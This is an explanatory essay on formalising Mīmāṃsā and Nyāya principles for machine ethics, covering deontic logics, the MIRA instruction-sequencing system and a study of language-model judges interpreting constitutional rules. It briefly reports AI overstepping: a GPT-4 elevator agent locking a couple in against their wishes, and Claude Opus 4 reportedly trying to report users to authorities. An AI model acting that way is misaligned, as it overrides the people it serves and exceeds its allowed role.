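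VCLA's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a text program that provides instructions for building a bomb. The norm against this is easy to write as O(¬explain_bomb). It is harder to write the rule for which texts count as explaining a bomb, which corresponds to the rule that moving north counts as eating a ghost. A chemistry lesson and bomb instructions may share most of their sentences. A second language model could classify the text, and Alcaraz lists such models among the tools for extracting facts from unstructured input. The prover's conclusions would then be only as reliable as that classification. None of the experiments described here tests a supervisor on a language-model agent.

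### Has any agent used a Mīmāṃsā logic?

Nobody appears to have run an agent on any of the Vienna team's Mīmāṃsā logics. In 2015, Ciabattoni and colleagues mentioned ethical machines only under future work, suggesting that such machines would need a way to manage conflicts between authorities. The 2021 supervisor was partly funded by the same WWTF grant as the Mīmāṃsā project, but it draws on Mīmāṃsā only for the principle behind its lesser-evil score. In *Normative Reasoning*, presented at a conference in June 2024, Ciabattoni (2024) still described the application of the Mīmāṃsā findings to autonomous agents as "preliminary ideas".

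These ideas belong to a newer project, TAIGER, which Ciabattoni runs with Ezio Bartocci and Thomas Eiter. According to WWTF's *Training and Guiding AI Agents with Ethical Rules*, the project has €799,570 in funding and runs from May 2023 to April 2027. Its known results use other tools. A 2025 paper on emergency planning after norm violations, listed on TU Wien's staff page *Sebastian Philipp Adam*, uses answer set programming, a general method for solving problems stated as logical rules. The logic of explicit allowances, which Ciabattoni and Dik developed alongside their work on Mīmāṃsā permissions, extends one of Åqvist's systems.

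Defeasible deontic logic was an understandable choice for the supervisor because it was fast, had a working prover, and derived what the agent must do now. Among the Mīmāṃsā systems, the specificity calculus comes closest, since it also works from a list of commands and a list of facts, but it would fail on the first Pac-Man example. Let ψ stand for "a scared ghost is in range to the north". From the command not to eat ghosts, and the fact that moving north when ψ holds counts as eating one, the calculus derives O(¬(north ∧ ψ)/ψ), a duty not to move north while a ghost is in range. The agent needs O(¬north/ψ), which does not follow because the calculus has no rule for using the condition to simplify the duty. A designer could write the ban on each move directly or add such a rule, but would have to check that the added rule does not bring back the contradictions that the conditions were there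 to prevent.

The Mīmāṃsā logics are also limited in how they handle time. Most cannot express that one action follows another, and Maṇḍana's can represent only one step ahead. An agent that must avoid dead ends has to consider longer sequences of actions. It also needs a memory of its past actions, since contrary-to-duty obligations can depend on past violations. Neufeld and colleagues had to add this memory separately, as facts that persist from one move to the next.

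The Mīmāṃsā formulas also omit who performs an act, so they don't specify which of two robots at a junction has the duty to wait. Ciabattoni and colleagues plan to let permissions vary between states, so that a rule could permit letting one robot cross when the other is not approaching, but they have not yet worked this out.

Finally, all of these systems start from facts already put into words. Ciabattoni leads another project with the philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Cristinel Mateis. WWTF's description of it calls acquiring norms and representing them in a form machines can use a central open problem of machine ethics. The same problem arises for facts. A camera produces an array of pixels, from which a program estimates whether a light is orange. Ciabattoni and colleagues intend to add operators for what a robot believes, which the Mīmāṃsā logics lack, so that the robot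 can reason about a light it may have misread.

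## MIRA: instructions for machines modelled on ritual instructions

Bama Srinivasan and Ranjani Parthasarathi drew on Mīmāṃsā to represent instructions, such as the steps of a recipe, so that a machine can put them in order and carry them out. They presented their system, MIRA, in *Mimamsa Inspired Representation of Actions (MIRA)* (2011) and *A Formalism for Action Representation Inspired by Mīmāṁsā* (2012). MIRA was four years old when Ciabattoni and colleagues described their logic as "a first bridge between formal logic and the Mīmāṃsā school", but it was a preliminary system and not a theory of obligation.

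Srinivasan and Parthasarathi added a full semantics and proofs in 2021. In *A Mīmāṁsā Inspired Framework for Instruction Sequencing in AI Agents* (2025), Srinivasan extended the system to the ordering of steps.

### Why start from imperatives

An instruction such as "Cook the rice" is neither true nor false, so a logic that defines valid inference as preserving truth does not apply to it directly. We can translate the instruction into a statement, such as "it is obligatory that you cook the rice", but Srinivasan objects that such translations often lead to paradoxes like Ross's letter. MIRA therefore keeps the imperative and evaluates it by what the agent intends and does.

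Mīmāṃsā only partly supports this choice, and it fits a logic of obligation at least as well. According to the Indian Philosophy Blog's *The Mīmāṃsā approach to the sentence meaning as something to be done* (2017), Mīmāṃsā authors held that Vedic sentences convey that something should be done, not that something exists, so perception and inference can never refute them. But the same post describes the Veda as a source of knowledge about duties, and a knowable duty looks more like a statement than a bare imperative. Maṇḍana went further, treating commands as information about means.

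Imperatives suit the tasks MIRA is for. Someone following a recipe needs to know which step comes next and whether the last one is done, even if they have no obligation to cook. Srinivasan and Parthasarathi also reviewed rival approaches from linguistics, logic and artificial intelligence in *A survey of imperatives and action representation formalisms* (2016) and proposed seven axes for comparing them.

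### Six forms and three values

The basic instruction is a pair: an action and a set of objects. "Cook rice in pot" becomes (cook, {rice, pot}), and "wait" becomes (wait, ∅), with no object. The 2025 grammar builds six kinds of formula from such pairs:

| Form | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | i | Cook the rice. |
| With a goal | i →ₚ p | Cook the rice in order to serve dinner. |
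| With a reason | τ →ᵣ φ | The guests have arrived, so cook the rice. |
| In sequence | φ →ᵢ ψ | Cook the rice, then add it to the dish. |
| Both, with a goal for each | (i →ₚ p₁) ∧ (j →ₚ p₂) | Cook rice for dinner and boil water for tea. |
| Either, for one goal | (i →ₚ θ) ⊕ (j →ₚ θ) | For dinner, cook rice or cook noodles. |

The last two forms match principles that Mīmāṃsā authors applied to commands. Commands with different purposes all apply, and commands can be alternatives only if they share a purpose. The 2021 version also had prohibitions, but the 2025 grammar has no negation for instructions, so it cannot express "do not open the oven".

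An instruction can have the value S (satisfied), V (violated) or N (no intention to achieve the goal). The instruction "boil water in order to make tea" has the value S if the agent intends to make tea and boils the water, and V if the agent intends to make tea but does not boil it. If the agent does not intend to make tea, the value is N, even if the agent boils water for some other reason. An unconditional instruction is S if the agent performs it successfully and V otherwise.

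N resembles the Mīmāṃsā treatment of elective duties. V fits less well, because it applies to someone who wants rain but skips the Kārīrī sacrifice, which is closer to Prabhākara's view than to Kumārila's. Perhaps V should mean only "not carried out", but it would then cover cases as different as a robot that refuses to cook, one that drops the pot and one that has not started yet.

The 2025 semantics has no separate clause for an instruction with a reason, so it is unclear what value "it is raining, so take an umbrella" has on a dry day. The philosopher Peter Vranas, who also works with three values, calls such an instruction "avoided". MIRA's value N cannot mean "avoided" here, because N depends on the agent's intention and not on the weather.

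Giving up statements of obligation does not solve Ross's puzzle either. An either-or instruction is satisfied when one half is, so anyone who satisfies "mail the letter" also satisfies "mail it or burn it". If a valid inference is one that preserves S, Ross's inference is valid. The grammar helps a little by requiring both halves to have the same goal, since burning a letter does not deliver it. But the system does not check whether an action serves the goal written beside it.

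### Six principles of order

Vedic rituals consist of many acts, and the texts often leave their order unclear. Mīmāṃsā authors recognised six grounds for deciding it:

- **Direct assertion (*śrutikrama*).** The text states the order. In an example from Wisdom Library's *Mimamsa interpretation of Vedic Injunctions (Vidhi)*, the priest who utters the call *vaṣaṭ* drinks first.
- **Purpose (*arthakrama*).** The order follows from what the acts are for. The Veda mentions the Agnihotra offering before the cooking of the gruel, but the gruel is what the sacrificer offers, so cooking comes first.
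- **Order as given (*pāṭhakrama*).** The acts follow the order of the text.
- **Position (*sthānakrama*).** When several rites come together at one point in a ritual, the rite that normally belongs there goes first.
- **Principal activity (*mukhyakrama*).** Auxiliary acts follow the order of the main acts they serve.
- **Iterative procedure (*pravṛttikrama*).** Someone who performs several acts on many objects takes the objects in the same order every time.

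Mīmāṃsā authors also ranked these grounds. Direct assertion comes first, and purpose ranks above the order of the text, which is why purpose prevails in the case of the gruel. Srinivasan formalises direct assertion, purpose and iterative procedure, but not the ranking. A machine would need the ranking whenever a manual lists steps in an order that defeats their purpose.

MIRA represents direct assertion as the arrow →ᵢ between two instructions. Its formulas do not record who performs an act, so they lose part of the *vaṣaṭ* example, which puts one drinker ahead of others. To order instructions by purpose, MIRA gives each one a reason and a goal, as in r₁ →ᵣ (i₁ →ₚ p₁). If the goal of one instruction is the reason for another (p₁ = r₂), the first comes before the second.

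### From a recipe to a checked sequence

One of Srinivasan's examples has three instructions: "pick rice", "cook rice in pot" and "add rice to dish". The check works as follows:

1. Split each instruction into an action and its objects: (pick, {rice}), (cook, {rice, pot}), (add, {rice, dish}).
2. Join them in order: ((pick {rice}) →ᵢ (cook {rice, pot})) →ᵢ (add {rice, dish}).
3. Check object dependency: neighbouring steps must share an object. Both pairs share the rice.
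4. Check functional dependency: each step must leave the shared object in the state that the next step requires. Picking leaves the rice raw, and cooking requires raw rice. Cooking leaves it cooked, and adding it to the dish requires cooked rice.

The sequence is valid. If we add the rice to the dish before cooking it, the steps still share the rice and pass line 3, but they fail line 4. Checking the sequence therefore depends mostly on the states, which are not in the text of the instructions, so somebody has to tell the system that the dish needs cooked rice.

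Srinivasan's paper opens with a harder recipe: pick noodles, cook noodles, chop tomato, fry and combine. Cooking the noodles and chopping the tomato share no object. A corollary in the paper makes any sequence with such a pair invalid, so it rejects a good recipe. The main theorem is less strict because it applies the two checks only where one step depends on the step before it.

But the theorem compares only neighbouring steps. If someone leaves out "cook noodles", the recipe still passes and the robot fries raw noodles. Picking noodles and chopping a tomato are independent, so there is nothing to check between them. Chopping and frying share the tomato, which is in the right state. MIRA in this form can detect some steps in the wrong order, but it cannot establish that a procedure is complete. Keeping a running record of every object's state and comparing each step with it would fix this.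 Classical planning systems such as STRIPS, from 1971, already use preconditions and effects this way.

### What the proofs establish

The validity theorem is closer to a definition than to a theorem. A sequence counts as valid if its dependent steps share objects in matching states, and the proof by induction assumes at each step that the states match.

Srinivasan then gives two deduction rules. Under the object rule, i₁ →ᵢ i₂ follows if i₁ leads to i₂ and the two share an object. Under the purpose rule, two instructions form a sequence if the goal of the first is the reason for the second. Srinivasan states that the rules are sound (every sequence they yield is valid and has the value S in some circumstances) and complete (they yield every such sequence).

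The soundness argument has gaps. Unless "leads to" already guarantees matching states, the object rule permits adding rice to a dish and then cooking it. The proof relies on the purpose rule to exclude such cases, but nothing requires anyone to use both rules. S also means that the agent has performed the steps, which a proof about the instructions cannot guarantee.

The proof also assumes that performing an action achieves its goal. Suppose a hotel robot has the instruction "ring the bell in order to wake the guest", followed by "the guest is awake, so serve breakfast". If the robot intends to wake the guest and rings the bell, the first instruction has the value S even if the guest stays asleep. The reason given in the second instruction is then false. Maṇḍana's logic avoids this problem because it requires an instrument to guarantee its result.

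### Exam scripts and fence panels

For repeated tasks, Srinivasan describes a teacher with 20 exam scripts of five questions each. The teacher can finish one script before starting the next, or mark the first question on all 20 scripts before moving on to the second. Mīmāṃsā authors discussed the same choice for actions performed on several grains. Unlike the Vienna team's basic logic, MIRA can write the two methods differently. For two scripts and two questions, with a₁ for marking the first question and a₂ for marking the second, the second method is:

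(a₁ script₁ ∥ a₁ script₂) →ᵢ (a₂ script₁ ∥ a₂ script₂)

The sign ∥ joins actions that can happen in any order, and the arrow means that the whole first group must finish before the second begins.

Another example is a robot that must apply primer and two coats of paint to ten fence panels, which takes 30 actions. If it finishes each panel before starting the next, it switches from one kind of coat to another 29 times. If it applies each coat to all the panels before starting the next coat, it switches twice. Srinivasan presents efficiency as a reason for studying such sequences, but the formulas contain no times or costs, so they cannot show which method is more efficient.

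The sign ∥ also leaves out the order that the Mīmāṃsā principle of iterative procedure was meant to settle. Under that principle, a painter who primed the panels from left to right would apply the next coat from left to right too, so every panel would have about the same time to dry. MIRA's formula allows the painter to start the second round with the panel primed last, while it is still wet.

### Applications without results

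Srinivasan's 2025 paper reports no experiment. It cites earlier applications of MIRA to special education in 2013 and to robots in 2017, and a 2025 paper with M. R. Vijayan on how language models reason about time. The special-education work concerns task analysis, in which a teacher breaks a skill such as hand-washing into small steps. Srinivasan and Parthasarathi also list planning and the classification of written instructions among MIRA's uses. Srinivasan gives no trial design or figures for any of these, so they are evidence that people can express such tasks in MIRA, but not that it works better than an ordinary list of steps.

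Srinivasan also mentions a web application, the MIRA AI Agent, which uses large language models to generate instructions and validate their order, but leaves the details to a later paper. One motive for the work is the view, drawn from 2024 research, that language models struggle to reason about time. Current models can order a short recipe with little trouble, so MIRA would be more useful to them as an independent check that people can inspect. But if a language model also does the validating, the proofs no longer guarantee the result.

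### A well-ordered procedure for a bad end

The 2025 system does not address whether anyone should carry out a procedure. It writes the command about the Śyena, a sacrifice meant to kill an enemy, as (perform, {Śyena}) →ₚ enemy dead. A person who intends the death and performs the sacrifice gets the value S. A person who intends it but holds back gets V, and a person with no such intention gets N. The best value therefore goes to someone who performs a sacrifice that Kumārila, Prabhākara and Maṇḍana all rejected. The 2025 grammar also has no way to express the ban on harm.

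This makes the values unsuitable as a measure of good conduct. If designers rewarded an agent for S, it would learn to complete harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones. If they punished it only for V, it could escape punishment by dropping the goal, which turns V into N. Designers would also have to decide what counts as a robot's intention and whether the goal in the formula belongs to the robot or to the person giving the instruction.

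A company might reasonably use MIRA to check a procedure for archiving customer records, in which it copies the records, verifies the copy and then deletes the originals. Given the right objects and states, MIRA would reject a version that deletes the originals before anyone has verified the copy. It would accept the correct version even if a court had ordered the company to keep the originals, so the company would need a separate system to account for its duties.

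Unlike the specificity calculus, MIRA records the purpose of each instruction. For the doctor who also runs a study, a designer can write (send full record →ₚ treatment) ∧ (send anonymised copy →ₚ study), which gives the doctor both versions. But the designer has to decide on both versions first, and MIRA has no rule for deriving that decision from the hospital's policy. It also has no rule for refusing the neighbour who asks for the same record.

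## Principles for reading ambiguous rules

The formal systems described so far start from rules whose meaning is already settled. Most metarules concern the earlier step of working out what a text commands. That step matters for AI because developers now govern language models partly through long documents in ordinary language, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a rule is ambiguous. The researchers told GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. They did not tell it how broadly to read "harm". When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 shut them in, reasoning that confinement was less harmful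 than infection. It kept the doors closed even after the researchers had told it twice that eight more hours had passed.

### Six kinds of evidence

The Vedas contain many hymns, substances and minor acts without making clear which ritual each belongs to. In *Mīmāṃsā Sūtra* 3.3.14, Jaimini ranks six kinds of evidence for deciding this, from the strongest to the weakest. The examples are from Wisdom Library:

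1. **Direct statement (*śruti*).** A word or its ending expresses the connection. In "sacrifice with rice grains", the instrumental case makes the rice a means to the sacrifice.
2. **Word meaning (*liṅga*).** A hymn with the words "I cut grass, the seat of the gods" belongs to the cutting of the grass.
3. **Syntactic connection (*vākya*).** One sentence promises that a sacrificer whose ladle is of palāśa wood will hear no bad name. No case ending marks the wood as serving the ladle, but the two words stand together, so the ladle should be of that wood.
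4. **Context (*prakaraṇa*).** Some minor offerings have no stated result, while the Full- and New-Moon Sacrifices have a result but lack a complete procedure. Each supplies what the other needs, like a man who has lost his horses and a man whose chariot has burnt.
5. **Position (*sthāna*).** If one passage lists sacrifices and another lists hymns, the first hymn goes with the first sacrifice.
6. **Name (*samākhyā*).** The "hotṛ's cup" is for the hotṛ, one of the priests, to drink from.

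The classical example of a conflict is a hymn that praises Indra. Its word meaning suggests using it to worship Indra, but a command directs the sacrificer to approach the household fire with it. The words for "household fire" have the accusative ending, which marks the fire as the object of worship. According to a commentator whom Wisdom Library cites, a reader who relies on word meaning needs four steps:

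1. Understand the hymn.
2. Recognise that it describes Indra.
3. Infer an unstated command, "Approach Indra with this hymn."
4. Use the hymn for Indra.

A reader who relies on the direct statement skips steps 2 and 3, because the text already gives the command. To keep the hymn for Indra, we would have to read "household fire" as a figurative name for him. The sacrificer therefore recites the hymn to the fire.

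All the weaker kinds of evidence support an unstated command, and the weaker the evidence, the more a reader has to infer. For example, the command that a king should play dice appears next to a bathing rite within the royal consecration. Its position connects the game to the bathing rite, but context, the stronger evidence, connects it to the consecration as a whole and prevails. Wisdom Library compares this to sending a rider and a walker to fetch the same thing, where the walker's journey is pointless once the rider has brought it.

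The comparison explains why a reader can stop at the strongest evidence, but not why the shortest route should lead to the right answer. Mīmāṃsā writers could not check the answer against an author's intention. But a human drafter can write the wrong word, and then the context may be a better guide than the direct statement.

The ranking could still settle some questions about a chatbot's guidelines. For example, a section headed "Medical questions" might include the rule "In every conversation, tell users who ask that you are an AI." This rule applies beyond medical questions because the direct statement "in every conversation" outranks the heading. If another rule in the section, "Add a warning", stands between two rules about drug doses, it applies to answers about doses rather than to all medical answers, because position also outranks the heading. The ranking identifies what a rule attaches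 to but not what a vague word covers, so it does not determine whether a question about vitamins counts as one about drug doses.

### Something new, and for a purpose

The metarule that every command must convey something new can reverse the apparent sense of a sentence. People eat meat without being told to, so "One should eat the five five-nailed animals" was read as a ban on eating any others.

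American lawyers can reach the same conclusion through the canon of negative implication, under which mentioning some things excludes others. The Mīmāṃsā argument also depends on what people would do without the rule. Suppose a medical assistant is given the rule "Answer questions about these five medicines." If it already answers questions about every medicine, the rule adds something only if it bans discussing the others. If it refuses all such questions by default, the rule adds something when read literally, and it excludes nothing. The same sentence could therefore change its meaning when retraining changes what the assistant does by default.

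A related metarule requires every command to have a purpose. Ciabattoni and colleagues distinguish this from the requirement that a command convey new information, because a sentence can have a purpose without being new. Mīmāṃsā authors concluded that a prohibition must concern something people are inclined to do or something another command prescribes. For example, a ban on eating disgusting food would be pointless if nobody wanted to eat it. This conclusion is a poor guide to safety rules, since a developer may sensibly forbid behavior that a model has never shown.

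In the Indian Philosophy Blog's *Hermeneutic principles in Mīmāṃsā*, Freschi also lists the principles that each prescription conveys only one duty and that an apparent repetition must have some other meaning. Both would cause trouble if applied to the 56 rules that He and colleagues adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. One rule is "Your response must be helpful, honest, and harmless," and eleven rules later it appears again with the adjectives in a different order. A Mīmāṃsā reader would divide each sentence into three commands and look for a difference between the two sets, though there is probably none. The principle about repetition suits a text that readers assume contains nothing superfluous, but in a list that people compiled it can produce meanings nobody intended.

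### Indian courts and Sanskrit compounds

The metarules have long been applied outside the Vedas. Deshpande (1998) notes in *Interpretation, Indian theories of* that Hindu religious law adopted Mīmāṃsā categories. According to Indica Today, jurists such as Vijñāneśvara used the principles to reconcile conflicting Smṛtis, and the Privy Council and British courts in India later referred to them.

The chief modern advocate of the Mīmāṃsā principles is the judge Markandey Katju. Katju (1993), in *The Mimansa Principles of Interpretation*, presented them partly to refute the colonial claim that Indians had achieved nothing worthwhile. In 2006, as a judge of India's Supreme Court, he applied one of them, the *guṇapradhāna* axiom, to a dispute over the customs value of imported goods. The axiom holds that whatever is subordinate must fit what is principal. Katju treated the Customs Act as principal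 and the valuation rules made under it as subordinate, so he read the rules to serve the Act. Katju (2007) cited this judgment in a case involving a union of sugarcane growers.

The Western maxim that a higher law prevails over a lower one would probably have led to the same result in the customs case. The Hindu reports that Katju and another judge, A. K. Ganguly, called for liberal use of the principles and regretted that lawyers quote English textbooks instead. These examples show that a judge can apply metarules to modern statutes, but the two judges' complaint suggests that Indian courts do not often do so.

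*A Mīmāṃsā-Based Framework for Disambiguating Compounds in Sanskrit* (Suraj and Satuluri, 2026) proposes using Mīmāṃsā principles in computing to interpret Sanskrit compounds, which often leave the relation between their parts unstated. One Vedic command prescribes a rite for a *niṣādasthapati*, a compound of Niṣāda, the name of a people, and *sthapati*, "chief". The word could mean a chief who is a Niṣāda, the chief of the Niṣādas, or someone whose chief is a Niṣāda. The metarule named after this case favours a reading in which the words keep their direct meaning, unless grammar or context rules it out.

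In the proposed procedure, a program lists every grammatical analysis of a compound and discards those ruled out by the word's gender, accent or ending. It then prefers direct meanings and checks them against the sentence and the wider context. If several readings remain, it marks the compound as context-dependent. For example, *pītāmbara* can mean a yellow garment or someone dressed in one. It means the garment after a verb for wearing, but describes the god Viṣṇu when it appears next to his name.

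Suraj and Satuluri are inconsistent about their main example. They first say that "chief of the Niṣādas" needs no secondary meaning and that context counts against "a chief who is a Niṣāda". Later they classify compounds of the "chief of" type as needing a secondary meaning and compounds of the other type as not needing one. A program that followed the later classification would choose the reading they first argued against. They have not yet implemented or tested the procedure.

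### Five judges and 56 rules

The most direct evidence on whether interpretive principles help AI systems comes from He and colleagues, who used Western legal canons. They studied constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses against written principles and its judgments shape the model being trained. If judges interpret the same principle differently, their judgments will train models differently.

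He and colleagues had five open language models judge whether chatbot responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, complied with a rule. Each model answered yes or no, and considered one rule at a time. The researchers tried all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000. They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of judges giving each answer. H is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

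For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of cases, about a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 21% of cases about a rule on respecting freedom of thought and religion, which was among the least disputed.

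Judges may disagree so much about the equality rule because it has no condition specifying when it applies. A response about fixing a printer neither recognises equality nor violates it, so one judge can call it a breach and another can call it compliant. A Mīmāṃsā reader would first ask whom the command addresses and when it applies. He et al. make a similar point that constitutional AI does not explicitly check whether a rule applies.

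They then added one of twelve interpretive strategies to the judges' instructions. The "narrow" strategy keeps to the wording, and the "broad" one follows the rule's purpose. The other ten are canons from a legal handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, including one that gives priority to specific instructions. The canon closest to the novelty metarule requires every word to add something. The figures below are average entropies.

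| The response must... | No strategy | Every word adds something | Lowest result, and its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55, negative implication |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57, every word adds something |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.43, negative implication |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40, broad, and reading the parts as compatible |
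| show caution | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42, reading the parts as compatible |

The canon that every word must add something gave the lowest average disagreement of the twelve strategies across the five rules, 0.52 compared with 0.67 without a strategy. For the rule on humanity's benefit, it was also the only strategy that removed more disagreement than it introduced where the judges had agreed. This is mildly encouraging for the novelty metarule, but the judges never saw two rules together, so they could apply the canon only to words within a rule. Mīmāṃsā authors also compared whole commands.

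It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the canons. Only the instructions with a strategy warned the judges that many rules are ambiguous, and that warning alone might have made them agree more. For the rule on assumptions, the narrow and broad strategies both reduced disagreement, although they favor opposite readings.

Without a strategy, all five judges leaned towards broad readings. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest that a broad reading of one of Anthropic's principles might explain why its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities. The principle favoured responses that are less risky for humanity in the long run. They acknowledge that a causal link is difficult to establish.

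In a separate experiment, a model rewrote five rules, and twelve versions of one judge, each with a different strategy, applied them. When "must discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became "must not promote or condone" them, the judges' disagreement, measured as entropy, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven human annotators saw no substantial change in meaning. A Mīmāṃsā author would see a large change, because the rewrite turned an obligation into a prohibition. A bread recipe, for example, satisfies the new rule but does nothing to oppose torture.

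Agreement on how to read a rule does not make the reading correct. One rewriting method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Its developers accept that the method does not guarantee a reading faithful to what the rule's author intended.

### What a Mīmāṃsā test would need

A comparable test of the metarules would have to give judges a whole document. Judges can use context, position and name as evidence only if they can see the surrounding rules and headings, and they cannot tell whether a command is new without reading the others. The test would also have to apply the six kinds of evidence as a ranked procedure. The results from He and colleagues do not show what happens when two canons conflict, because they tested each canon separately.

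The test cases should include some where a rule's wording and its heading suggest different readings. Judges would need a third possible answer, "this rule does not apply". Researchers would also need correct answers for comparison, perhaps from the people who wrote the rules. For ritual cases, they could use the solutions in Śabara's commentary, but a language model may have been trained on these, so the researchers would have to disguise the cases.

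The most important control groups would be judges given a warning about ambiguity but no principle, to measure the effect of the warning alone, and judges given the nearest Western canons. If the judges given Western canons did equally well, the Mīmāṃsā versions would be historically interesting but add nothing in practice. The test should also use current models, since the five judges in the 2025 study are much weaker than today's best models, which may disagree less often or disagree about different rules.

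### A closed text and an open conversation

The main objection to using metarules this way, which Ciabattoni and colleagues raise themselves, is that metarules work on a closed body of rules, whereas each new message in a conversation can change the meaning of earlier ones.

Suppose a user tells an assistant "Keep your answers short" and later "Explain every step." A Mīmāṃsā reader would assume that both commands still apply and look for a reading that gives each a purpose, perhaps short answers in general and full ones for calculations. But the user may have changed their mind, and the next message may make this clear. Nobody can revise the Vedas, so Mīmāṃsā authors did not need a rule about changes of mind.

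The objection is weaker for the developer's document, which stays the same throughout a conversation. A developer could apply the metarules to it in advance and treat the user's messages as facts about the situation. This would work for a rule that forbids help with weapons, whatever the user writes, but it would work less well for a rule that requires the assistant to follow the user's instructions, because the assistant has to interpret those instructions too.

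Freschi's view of the metarules' range leaves room for such a use. She wrote on the blog that the hermeneutic ones could apply only to texts similar to the Vedas, such as a body of laws. A developer's document is closer to a body of laws than to a conversation. When a commenter objected that most of these metarules describe how sentences work in general, Freschi replied that Kumārila and Prabhākara clearly tried to go beyond the Veda, but that she was not sure Śabara did.

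But such a document may contradict itself, a possibility Mīmāṃsā authors ruled out for the Veda. He et al. point out that Anthropic's principle of being as helpful as possible often conflicts with its safety principles. When Anthropic invited the public to propose principles, some participants wanted AI to have emotions and others did not. Under one American canon, if two provisions adopted together truly contradict each other, neither takes effect. A Mīmāṃsā reader would have to keep searching for a reading that saves both, or treat them as options. Either approach could hide a mistake the developer would want to know about and correct.

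### Principles still need judgment

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) raises a more general difficulty, drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, and on a study by Buyl and colleagues of the data used to train models. To produce this data, a person or a model chooses the better of two responses. Sometimes the relevant principles all favour one response, but in a large portion of cases they conflict or none is decisive. The judge then has to use discretion, and the resulting label does not record how the judge used it.

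Metarules could guide that discretion, but they are principles themselves. One metarule favours the direct meaning unless context rules it out, and someone has to decide whether it does. Suraj and Satuluri accept that such maxims do not work mechanically and depend on judgment about context. Mīmāṃsā authors also argued mostly about which metarule applied.

The results of He and colleagues fit this argument. None of the twelve strategies reduced average entropy below 0.40 on any of the five disputed rules. But most did reduce it, and Razeghi does not claim that guidance is useless. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle prevailed over another so others can review the decision. Śabara's commentary does something like this by setting out a first answer and a reply before each conclusion.

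Razeghi also argues that tests on fixed responses can miss failures that appear only when a model writes its own. A model might respond to an unclear rule by refusing, giving a partial answer or asking the user what they meant, and its choice affects the rest of the conversation. The five judges only graded a chatbot's existing responses, so their disagreements do not show how they would act under the same rules.

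## Nyāya on knowledge and on what a command says

An agent that understands a rule still has to find out whether the rule applies. In the medical records example, the hospital assistant must send the full record to a requester who is treating the patient, and the specificity calculus takes as given that she is. A real assistant would have only a login, a message and perhaps a staff rota from which to judge this. Nyāya authors made this kind of judgment their main subject. Later Nyāya authors also analysed a command as information about an act, and this information can be true or false.

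### Four sources of knowledge

Gaṅgeśa's main work, the *Jewel*, has a chapter on each of the four knowledge sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) explains how each produces knowledge:

- Perception begins when a sense organ connects with an object.
- Inference begins when someone recognises a sign and remembers what always accompanies it.
- Comparison teaches what a word refers to. A forester tells a student that a gavaya, a kind of buffalo, is like a cow. When she later meets such an animal, she knows that this is what "gavaya" means.
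- Testimony is a statement by someone who knows the truth and wants to pass it on without deceiving.

Most of what reaches a software agent is testimony or an inference from it. Even the staff rota is a statement that somebody made.

In Nyāya, a genuine source of knowledge never misleads. Someone who mistakes a piece of shell for silver has undergone a process that only resembles perception. People often cannot tell the difference at the time, so Gaṅgeśa allows them to presume that what they seem to learn is true unless they have a reason to doubt it. If a doubt arises, they can act on the belief and see whether the action succeeds, as when drinking something confirms that it was water. They can also look for signs of a good or faulty source, such as a speaker's habit of lying. Mīmāṃsā authors held that knowledge needs no such check because it certifies itself. Gaṅgeśa replied that nobody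 could then doubt a true perception, although people sometimes do.

The presumption of truth is risky for an assistant that anyone can write to, since a competent liar gives no sign of lying. The assistant also cannot test a claim by acting on it, because by then it has sent the record, so it would have to check the source first.

Gaṅgeśa also rejected the Mīmāṃsā view that the Vedas have no author. He thought a hearer sometimes needs to know what the speaker intended, for example when a sentence has several meanings. His view fits a company's rulebook better than the Mīmāṃsā view, since the people who wrote the rules can often explain what they meant.

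### From smoke to fire in five steps

When Nyāya authors set out an inference to convince somebody else, they used five steps. The stock example is a mountain with smoke rising from it:

1. Thesis: there is fire on the mountain.
2. Reason: because there is smoke.
3. Rule and example: wherever there is smoke, there is fire, as in a kitchen.
4. Application: the mountain has smoke of this kind.
5. Conclusion: therefore there is fire on the mountain.

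A modern logician needs only the reason, the rule and the conclusion. The Nyāya argument also includes an example because the rule comes from experience, and both parties have seen smoke and fire together in a kitchen. A lake, which has neither, can support the rule as a negative example. The application joins the sign and the rule in a single thought. Ghosh (2023), in *The Concept of Anumāna in Navya-nyāya*, translates the Sanskrit word for this thought as "consideration" and reports that later Nyāya authors defined inference as the knowledge this thought produces.

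The rule states a pervasion (*vyāpti*). Fire pervades smoke, meaning that it is present wherever smoke is. Gaṅgeśa admitted that even hundreds of observations cannot guarantee a pervasion. People thought that iron could scratch anything made of earth until they came across diamonds. He answered the general sceptic by arguing that someone who lights a fire whenever they want smoke does not really doubt that fire causes it. This answer works only for regularities that people already rely on, so it does not support a rule that a machine has just learned from data and that nobody has yet acted on.

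### Reasons that fail

The school's founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, lists five defects that make something only appear to be a reason:

- The reason deviates: it also occurs where the conclusion is false.
- The reason is contradictory: it proves the opposite. "Sound is eternal because someone produces it" fails this way, since things that are produced come to an end.
- An equally well-supported reason points to the opposite conclusion.
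- The reason is unestablished. "The lake is on fire because it is smoky" fails because the lake is not smoky.
- We already know that the conclusion is false, as with any argument that fire is cold.

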